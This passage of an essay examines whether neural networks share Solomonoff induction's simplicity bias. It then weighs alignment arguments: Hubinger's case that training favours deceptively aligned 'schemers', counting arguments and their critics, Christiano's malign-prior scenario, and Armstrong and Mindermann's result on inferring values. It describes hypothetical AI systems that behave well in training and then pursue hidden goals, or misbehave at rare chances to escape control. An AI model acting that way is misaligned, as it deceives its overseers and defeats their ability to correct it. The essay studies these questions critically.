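Here δ is the step between neighbouring values that a weight may take, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

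The proof converts networks to programs and back. To describe a network, we can list its non-zero weights and say where each one is, which takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of how many there are. To turn a program into a network, we can store the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and have the rest of the network read the pattern and run it. Both conversions lead to the same formula.

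The theorem requires a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, with memory that grows as it runs, so that it can carry out any computation. Most networks do not work this way, although Musat says such designs are gaining adoption. The theorem also describes the smallest weights possible across all networks of this kind, whatever their size, and training may not find them.

Musat uses the size of a network's weights to derive an upper limit on its error on new data, and this limit also depends on the fixed precision δ. Suppose a network has a million weights of size 0.1, and δ is 0.001. If we measure the weights by their squares, each one counts as much as 10,000 weights of the smallest nonzero size. The limit then guarantees nothing unless there are more than about 130 billion training examples.

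Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the simplest function, whereas Solomonoff's method averages over all functions. Musat therefore asks whether random weights would reproduce the universal prior and finds evidence that they would not. He considers ever larger networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. He leaves open whether the first case could still lead to a sensible prior over programs.

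Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, look for networks inside the universal prior. They consider a Bayesian who averages a model's predictions over all settings of its parameters, such as a network's weights. The universal prior contains a program that does almost the same thing. It uses random digits to choose a small region of the possible settings, predicts with the setting at the centre of the region, and keeps narrowing the region as more data arrive. The probability the program gives to any data differs from the Bayesian's by a factor of at most about 5.2, however long the data are.

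By dominance, the universal prior's total surprise therefore exceeds the Bayesian's by at most a constant. For data drawn independently from one source, and under further technical conditions, its excess over the best single setting is at most about

λ log n

where n is the number of observations and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of how many parameters the model effectively uses. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters and a million observations, that gives about 10,000 bits. In a network many settings can compute the same function, since a unit's incoming weights make no difference when its outgoing weights are zero. If λ is 50 instead of 500, the figure falls to about 1,000 bits.

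This result links two notions of simplicity, but it bounds only the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. It shows that the universal prior does nearly as well as the Bayesian network, as we already expected from dominance, but not the converse. Troiani and Murfet say it is "no great surprise" that the prior contains Bayesian learning. Their main technical achievement is a single program that works for every amount of data. The theorem also requires the model's probabilities to be computable and to stay above some fixed positive number. It covers an exact Bayesian average, whereas gradient descent usually returns one setting of the weights.

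### Compression as the network measures it

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) test a prediction about ordinary trained networks. They treat a network as if it were choosing the shortest two-part description of its training data, where the first part describes a model and the second corrects the model's errors. Suppose a crude model takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a better model takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.3. The crude model gives the shorter total description when there are fewer than 5,000 examples, and the better model does when there are more.

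To test whether networks switch at the predicted point, the researchers trained them to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark at the edge of the picture also gave clues to the label. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable, because its connection with the label varied between groups of pictures. The watermarks were very informative, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them.

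The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the shape of the digit when they had more. In a second set-up, they relied on shape first and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

The bias towards simplicity did not always help. In the first set-up it led the networks to rely on colour, which would fail on pictures where colour and label were unrelated. In the second it helped by delaying their reliance on watermarks, which would fail in the same way.

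These results support the idea that networks trade simplicity against fit, but a simple model here is by definition one that the network learns from few examples. To estimate how many bits a model takes, Marty and colleagues train a network on data in which only one clue is informative, then add up its extra loss before it has learned to use that clue. So the theory predicts which clue a network will use from how quickly the same kind of network learns each clue by itself. This prediction is useful and could have failed, but it is not evidence about the length of programs on a universal machine. If networks learned some short program very slowly, this measure would count it as complex.

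### Whether simplicity would explain good predictions

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that any of these biases leaves a gap in the explanation. As they reconstruct the usual argument, its proponents identify a property that training favours among the functions that fit the data, such as small weights, smooth curves or low Kolmogorov complexity. They call this property simplicity and assume that simpler functions predict better. Classical theorems prove something similar for simple classes of functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. In their view, the word "simplicity" now takes the place of a theorem and makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

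Some theorems are about individual functions. One is Musat's limit on the error, which rests on the guarantee that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give for hypotheses weighted by description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss similar bounds for compressed networks and argue that these are informative only if functions with short descriptions fit the data. Whether they do depends on the problem.

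When a network fits its data with a function that has a short description in a language we chose beforehand, we can explain why it does well on new examples. That still leaves open why real data have labels that such functions fit.

Solomonoff's theorems would leave the same question open. Suppose a Bayesian averages over all 2^128 functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiment. If the functions have equal weight, the limit on total surprise is 128 bits, one for every label, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. In the networks with the weakest bias, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as they would be under equal weighting, which lowers the limit for those functions to about 45 bits. A stronger bias lowers it further. But, as in the example with swapped weights, the limit depends only on the weight of the target function, not on its simplicity.

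Mingard and colleagues use another bound with this property. It says that a network's error on new examples is at most roughly

ln(1/P(S))/m

where P(S) is the chance that random weights fit all m training labels. If one random setting in a million fits 64 labels, the error is at most about 22 per cent. The formula contains no measure of simplicity. Simplicity comes in only as a description of which labels random weights are likely to fit.

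Their explanation is more careful than the argument that Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise, because it explicitly combines the bias with structure in the data. The researchers acknowledge that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, the strong bias gives no advantage on average over all possible targets. In the experiments with seven-digit inputs, they knew which target functions were simple because they chose them, but for images they can only cite other work suggesting that the data are relatively simple.

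Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to supply the missing premise. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks reveals something deep about the structure of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that this success might be evidence that the world is simple, but point out that we can't use the world's simplicity to explain the success unless we have an independent reason to believe the world is simple.

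A second way is to credit the people who produce the data. They decide which pictures to collect, how to crop them and which ten categories to sort them into, and these decisions may leave patterns that are easy to find. This seems plausible for a curated set of photographs but less so for text gathered from the whole internet. A third way is to make a separate assumption for each field, which is easier to defend but gives up a general Occam's razor.

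### An experiment to separate the two biases

Evidence that networks favour strings that a particular compressor can shorten is not yet evidence that they favour short programs. A Lempel-Ziv compressor detects repetition. The binary digits of π contain no repetition it can exploit, so by its measure they are as complex as coin tosses, even though a short program prints them. Alaskandarani and Dingle mention this example and do not expect such digits to be common outputs of a system that runs only a narrow range of computations, even if the underlying computer is universal.

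We could use sequences like these to tell the two biases apart. Suppose we give networks long lists of labels, one at a time, and retrain them as each list grows. Each time, we record the probability they give to the next label. The two kinds of bias lead to different expectations:

| Labels | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Shortest program | Learner biased towards repetition | Universal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
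| 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on | Low | Short | Learns them | Learns them |
| Binary digits of π | High | Short | Stays near chance | Learns them |
| Coin tosses | High | Long | Stays near chance | Stays near chance |

A program for π might take 1,000 bits in an ordinary language, so a list of 128 labels is too short to separate the second row from the third. With inputs of twenty binary digits, the list has about a million labels. By the halving argument, Solomonoff's predictor would give the correct label a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, while a learner at chance would be wrong about 500,000 times.

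This test does not depend much on the choice of universal machine. A different machine would change the 1,000 bits, but each machine has a fixed limit that the total surprise for π stays below, however long the list grows. If a network's total keeps rising by about one bit per label, as it would for coin tosses, a longer list makes it harder to attribute that rise to the choice of machine.

A second part of the experiment would look for simple functions that networks rarely produce. One example is the function that checks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, which a program of fixed length can compute for inputs of any size. We could measure how many training examples networks need to learn this function as the inputs get longer. If they kept needing more examples at a much faster rate than for other functions with programs of similar length, the networks would lack the lower limit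 that the universal prior has.

By Putnam's argument, every computable learner fails on some computable sequence, so no network could pass all such tests. The tests would be useful for showing which short programs networks learn, and in particular whether they miss those that run for a long time. The networks should start from random weights, because a large language model may have memorised the digits of π from its training text.

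## What follows for alignment arguments from simplicity

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some researchers argue that training favours deceptive systems because their goals take fewer bits to specify, and others argue that the universal prior would mislead anyone who relied on it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that simplicity cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes. Solomonoff's theorems alone cannot settle these questions, because they hold whichever hypotheses get the larger weights.

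### Whether deceptive goals are shorter

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a system that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own long-term goal later, when nobody can correct it. He calls this deceptive alignment. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls such systems schemers.

Hubinger assumes that developers train the system on tasks so varied and difficult that it can do well only if it fully understands what they want. An honest system and a deceptive one then give the same answers throughout training, so the training data don't favour either one. Which one develops depends on the biases of the training method, just as a network that could sort pictures equally well by colour or by shape ends up using whichever its training favours.

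Hubinger considered two possibilities. If early accidents in training strongly affect the result, we have to ask which changes training is likely to make first, and program length hardly matters. If all training runs end in much the same place, we can ask which solution is simplest. He leaned slightly towards the second, the only one in which his argument depends on algorithmic simplicity.

He divides each system into a model of the world, a procedure for finding ways to achieve goals, and a goal. Honest and deceptive systems need roughly the same world model and procedure, so he compares their goals. An honest system's goal has to match what the developers want, which may be complicated. A deceptive system can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because any such goal gives it the same reason to behave well for now. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, only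 the honest system's description gets longer.

A deceptive system must also know what the developers want, or it could not imitate an honest one. Hubinger replies that it can work this out from its world model while it runs, so its weights do not have to store the developers' wishes as a goal. But an honest system could use the same world model, with a goal that points to "whatever the developers want" instead of describing it in full. Hubinger thinks a correct pointer is still hard to specify. He compares such systems to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.

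The argument therefore depends on whether a correct pointer takes more bits than the shortest long-term goal. Hubinger thinks it does, but he doesn't know by how much. He suggests that developers might easily overcome a difference of 10 bits, while a difference of 10,000 might require them to change their training methods fundamentally.

### A 20-bit advantage

Suppose that in one programming language a correct pointer takes 50 bits and the shortest long-term goal takes 30. If each system's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length, the deceptive system is about a million times as probable as the honest one. Now suppose another language has a built-in command that does much of the pointer's job, so the pointer takes only 20 bits while the goal still takes 30. The honest system is now about a thousand times as probable as the deceptive one.

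| Language | Correct pointer | Long-term goal | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the command | 50 bits | 30 bits | About 1,000,000 to 1 for deception |
| With the command | 20 bits | 30 bits | About 1,000 to 1 for honesty |

Thirty bits is a small change, since a translator between two ordinary programming languages can easily be longer than that. Both systems predict every training answer equally well, so the odds between them are the same after training as before it, however many examples the developers use. The usual reply from defenders of Solomonoff induction, that enough data will outweigh the choice of language, therefore fails here.

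A better reply is that the developers' network and training method already determine the language. If we ran the same training a thousand times, some proportion of the runs would produce deceptive systems, whatever language we used to describe them. But we have to study the training method to learn that proportion. Carlsmith calls Hubinger's measure "re-writing simplicity", because it is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. If one system's program is 20 bits shorter in Python, we can infer that training is more likely to produce that system only if the bias of training matches Python length to within 20 bits.

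This criticism does not undermine Hubinger's premise that training data cannot distinguish between two systems with the same training behaviour, or his conclusion that the bias of training then determines which one training produces. But his claim that this bias favours deception does not follow from program length alone.

### Counting functions and counting programs

A related argument is based on the number of possibilities rather than their description length. Carlsmith gives a strict version, in which schemers can have a very wide range of goals and non-schemers need fairly specific ones, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. He puts more trust in a "hazy" version, which holds only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: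 if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They show that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network was trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers nearly everywhere else, but the network still learned to add numbers it had not seen.

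Networks can also be trained to reach bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the rest, and their weights were often close to those of networks that had learned well. Ordinary training avoids such solutions, so it does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data.

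Hubinger answered that one should count programs rather than functions. For example, suppose a program has 20,000 bits of memory. A rule for addition might take 1,000 bits, and the other 19,000 could contain anything without changing the answers. A table of the 992 training answers, at 15 bits each, takes 14,880 bits and leaves 5,120 free. So programs that contain the rule outnumber those that contain the table by more than 2^13,000 to one. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will learn to add.

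This answers the comparison with overfitting. It also answers another parody in Belrose and Pope's essay, on which the simplest thing for a network to do is output a constant for every input outside the training set. To do that, the network would have to recognise which inputs were in the training set, and storing a description of them takes memory.

But counting programs is the argument from indifference again, in which short programs gain weight because there are more ways to pad them. Steven Byrnes, in a later discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay, calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. If so, a count of schemers depends on the language just as their description length does. The command in the second language shortens the pointer by 30 bits, which leaves 30 more bits for padding and multiplies the number of honest programs by about a billion.

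Belrose and Pope also raise this objection, writing that if we assign short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood". The intuition that one goal is simpler than another would then give no independent evidence about which one training will produce. Sterkenburg makes essentially the same criticism of Solomonoff's priors.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that future systems will have a separate goal. Suppose a hospital's planning software asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans, it might tell the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They think it would not choose a plot against the hospital's managers, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans. The software's behaviour depends on the language model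 and the classifier together, so it would be misleading to treat the classifier's score as the system's goal and count the alternatives to it.

This weakens Hubinger's three-part division, but some trained systems may still have a goal that we could replace without changing the rest of the system. Whether a given system does depends on how it works internally.

### Length, running time and weights

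Discussions of simplicity in neural networks often mix up three quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Which system it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Bits needed to write the algorithm in a chosen language | Whichever goal is shorter in that language |
| Running time | Steps needed to produce an answer | Usually the honest system |
| Description in the weights | How precisely the network's weights must be set | Depends on the network and how it learns |

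The universal prior does not depend on running time, so a ten-line program that needs a trillion years has the same weight as one that finishes at once. Hubinger accepts that a bias towards speed would count against deception, because a deceptive system has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should behave well, while an honest system can start working on the task immediately.

How much this matters depends on the penalty. Levin proposed in 1973 to add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that each doubling of the time adds one bit. If deception makes a system 10 per cent slower, the penalty rises by only 0.14 bits. The deceptive system would have to run about a million times as long as the honest one to lose a 20-bit advantage. A fixed limit on the number of steps matters only if the honest system fits within it and the deceptive one doesn't. A penalty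 of one bit per step would outweigh the 20 bits if deception took more than 20 extra steps.

Hubinger thinks a strong bias towards speed is impractical because it makes systems predict badly. He cites translation networks of different sizes, which did worst on new sentences at about the size where they could first fit their training data. Larger networks did better. He infers that the smallest computation that fits the data generalises badly.

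However, the experiment doesn't separate speed from description length. The smallest network that fits the data needs the fewest steps, but it also has the fewest weights. If we measure description length by the number of weights, we could equally conclude that short descriptions generalise badly. Hubinger avoids this conclusion by measuring the length of the algorithm when written as a program. He supposes that larger networks can find algorithms that are shorter by this measure but take more computation. The experiment did not measure program length, and Musat's theorem about small weights and short programs does not cover most ordinary networks.

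Hubinger also mentions a penalty on average running time over all inputs, which might arise if developers reward systems for reaching answers in fewer written steps. A system would then save time on easy questions by answering directly. But Hubinger expects that hard questions would still need long reasoning, some of which could be deceptive.

His more general reason for trusting simplicity over speed is that real-world data are "simplicity-distributed", meaning that simple patterns really are more common. This assumes that the world is simple, which a justification of Occam's razor was not supposed to do. Even if the assumption is true of the training data, honest and deceptive systems fit those data equally well, so we would need a further argument to conclude that a trained system's goals are simple too.

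### Simplicity as a reason for reassurance

The same objections apply to the argument that simplicity will make AI systems safe. One might argue that honesty is simpler than deception because an honest system doesn't need to track a cover story as well as the truth. In the example with two languages, this amounts to choosing the language with the built-in command. If the choice of language undermines the million-to-one odds for deception, it also undermines the thousand-to-one odds for honesty.

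Belrose and Pope put the probability that future systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith estimated about 25 per cent for systems that are capable of scheming and are trained with standard methods to pursue goals. Refuting the counting argument does not by itself support the lower number, because removing an argument that gives no evidence leaves us with whatever probability our other evidence supports.

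Belrose and Pope do offer other evidence. They note that training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to behave very differently when it detects a subtle sign that it could escape. This is some reason to expect schemers to be harder to learn, but not a strong reason, because networks learn many other abrupt changes. For example, the word "not" in a question can reverse the correct answer, and language models usually respond accordingly. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. But a system that writes out its reasoning before it answers does not need to do it all in one pass through the network.

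Their broadest argument is that networks usually generalise the way people want, since they would otherwise have little commercial value. A commenter on the essay supports this with an experiment on a game-playing agent. The coin in the game had always been at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to look for it, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those games.

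Byrnes replied that the agent was far too limited to scheme. A strange goal could survive the agent's training only if pursuing it directly happened to produce the right moves, and few goals do. But a system that can plan to behave well during training could have almost any long-term goal and still make the right moves. Success with limited agents is therefore good evidence about how training selects between simple patterns, but much weaker evidence about systems that understand their own training.

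Learning theory does not fill this gap. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, its guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A chance to escape human control may never occur in that distribution. If one occurs only once in a million cases, a system could misbehave at every such chance and still meet a guarantee that its error rate is below 1 per cent.

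Both sides would do better to measure the bias of a particular training method. They could train many systems that are capable of deception, record how often deception appears, and test whether description length in a language chosen beforehand predicts the results. Even if it predicted them well, the finding would apply only to systems similar to those in the experiment.

### Whether the universal prior is malign

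In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior includes programs containing beings who would deliberately mislead the prior's users. Mark Xu explained and defended the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign* (2020). The argument concerns the exact universal prior, and the deception comes from these hypothetical beings rather than from a trained network.

Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that people elsewhere might use the universal prior to make important decisions. To influence those decisions, the beings could arrange an easily located part of their universe, such as a row of very bright stars, so that a short program reading it would print the data those people had observed. The program would match the data until an important moment and then print a false prediction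 that served the beings' aims.

A direct hypothesis about a camera's data must describe the laws of physics and specify where the camera is. Suppose the laws take 300 bits and the location takes 250, for a total of 550. The other universe's laws might also take 300 bits, while the location of the beings' message might take only 50. The beings do not know whose data to imitate, so they must divide their efforts among many possible users. If the camera's owner gets a share of 2^(−100), that adds 100 bits, for a total of 450. The misleading hypothesis would then have 2^100 times the weight of the true one.

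Christiano expects such an advantage because the beings can concentrate on data that affect important decisions. The direct hypothesis has to pick out one camera from all the places in the universe where someone could collect data, most of which nobody will ever use.

The convergence theorem limits the mixture's errors but not the harm each one does. By the halving argument, if the true hypothesis in this example is deterministic, the misleading hypotheses can make the mixture give the true digit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. But the beings could save these errors for the decisions that matter most, so making few errors does not guarantee that the universal prior is safe.

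The 100-bit advantage depends on the universal machine. We could build a machine with a short code for the region around the camera, which might shorten the description of the camera's location from 250 bits to 50. The true hypothesis would then have 2^100 times the weight of the misleading one. The beings could try to guess which machines people use, but they would have to divide their efforts among those machines too. Xu's conclusion therefore requires the beings' advantage to be large on the machine we actually choose, which the invariance theorem does not guarantee.

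The argument also relies on unlimited computation. A program limited to 1,000 steps cannot simulate a universe in which life evolves. Levin's milder penalty adds about 399 bits for a simulation of 10^120 steps. However, a direct hypothesis that simulates our own universe to predict the camera's data may take as long, so the penalty might not change the odds between the two. It would instead favour faster approximations to both. We would then need to know whether a fast program could contain a planner that misleads its users, which the argument about simulated universes does not settle.

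The beings must also have a motive. They can gain only if someone bases important decisions on the prior, but nobody can compute it exactly. They might expect people to use approximations, although an approximation people can run will leave out most programs in which such beings could exist.

Christiano's argument is therefore a warning that low total error does not make a predictor safe to rely on. It has not established that misleading programs dominate the universal prior on every reasonable machine. It is even weaker evidence about neural networks, which, as Belrose and Pope point out, do not resemble Solomonoff induction. Hubinger's argument about deceptive training does not depend on simulated universes, so objections to Christiano's argument do not affect it.

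### Separating values from errors

Developers might hope to avoid specifying human values by having an AI system infer them from what people do. People make mistakes, so the system would have to work out which actions reflect their values and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to tell the two apart.

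They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. An explanation of the policy has two parts: a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns values into actions and includes any errors. Writing p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy, an explanation fits if

p(R) = π

Suppose Anna loses most of her chess games against her nephew. She may be trying to win and playing badly, or she may want him to win and be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any values can explain her behaviour if we combine them with a suitable planner, a rule that turns values into actions. For instance, the planner could produce the same moves whatever she wanted.

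Simplicity might seem to rule out such explanations, but some absurd ones are very short:

| Anna's supposed values | Her supposed planner |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly rational |
| None | Does what she does, whatever her values |
| To avoid doing what she does | Perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option |

Each of these absurd explanations consists of a description of Anna's policy and a short fixed addition. No explanation, including the true one, can be shorter by more than a constant, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true explanation to be considerably longer, because it also contains information that the policy lacks about which of her actions were mistakes.

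Any explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. If we reverse all of Anna's values and have the planner reverse them again before using them, her behaviour stays the same. In an ordinary language the reversed explanation may be 10 bits longer, which would make the original about a thousand times as probable. But a language in which the reversed planner is basic would reverse those odds, as with "green" and "grue".

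More observations of Anna's behaviour cannot help, because all these explanations make the same predictions about it. Solomonoff's predictor would learn to predict her moves very accurately without determining whether she wanted to win. Saying that she regrets a move is also behaviour, and we have to assume she is sincere before we can treat the move as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and conclude that we need them.

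The constants leave a small gap in the proof. If they add up to 50 bits, the true explanation could be 50 bits shorter than the absurd ones in some language, which would make it about 10^15 times as probable. But we would need a reason to trust that language for inferring Anna's values, and any such reason would be an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

Of the three arguments, this one is the least vulnerable to criticism of Occam's razor, because it claims only that simplicity is insufficient. It also counts against the reassuring idea that a system able to predict people will thereby discover what they value.

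Belrose and Pope might reply that the question has no further answer. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, when the dots it meets are usually flies. They think that looking for one exact goal behind the frog's behaviour is a mistake, and that we only need a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. This answer is reasonable if we only want a system to imitate people, since it can predict what Anna would do without separating her values from her errors, but it doesn't help if we want the system to do better than she would. For example, if a chess program takes over her game, we have to determine whether it should try to win or lose.

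Developers can look inside an AI system, and psychologists can study how people make decisions, so both have more evidence than behaviour alone. If they found that one part of a system compared outcomes and another part introduced random slips, they would have good reason to treat the slips as errors. But they would still be assuming that the comparison represents the system's values, and a preference for short programs does not supply that assumption.
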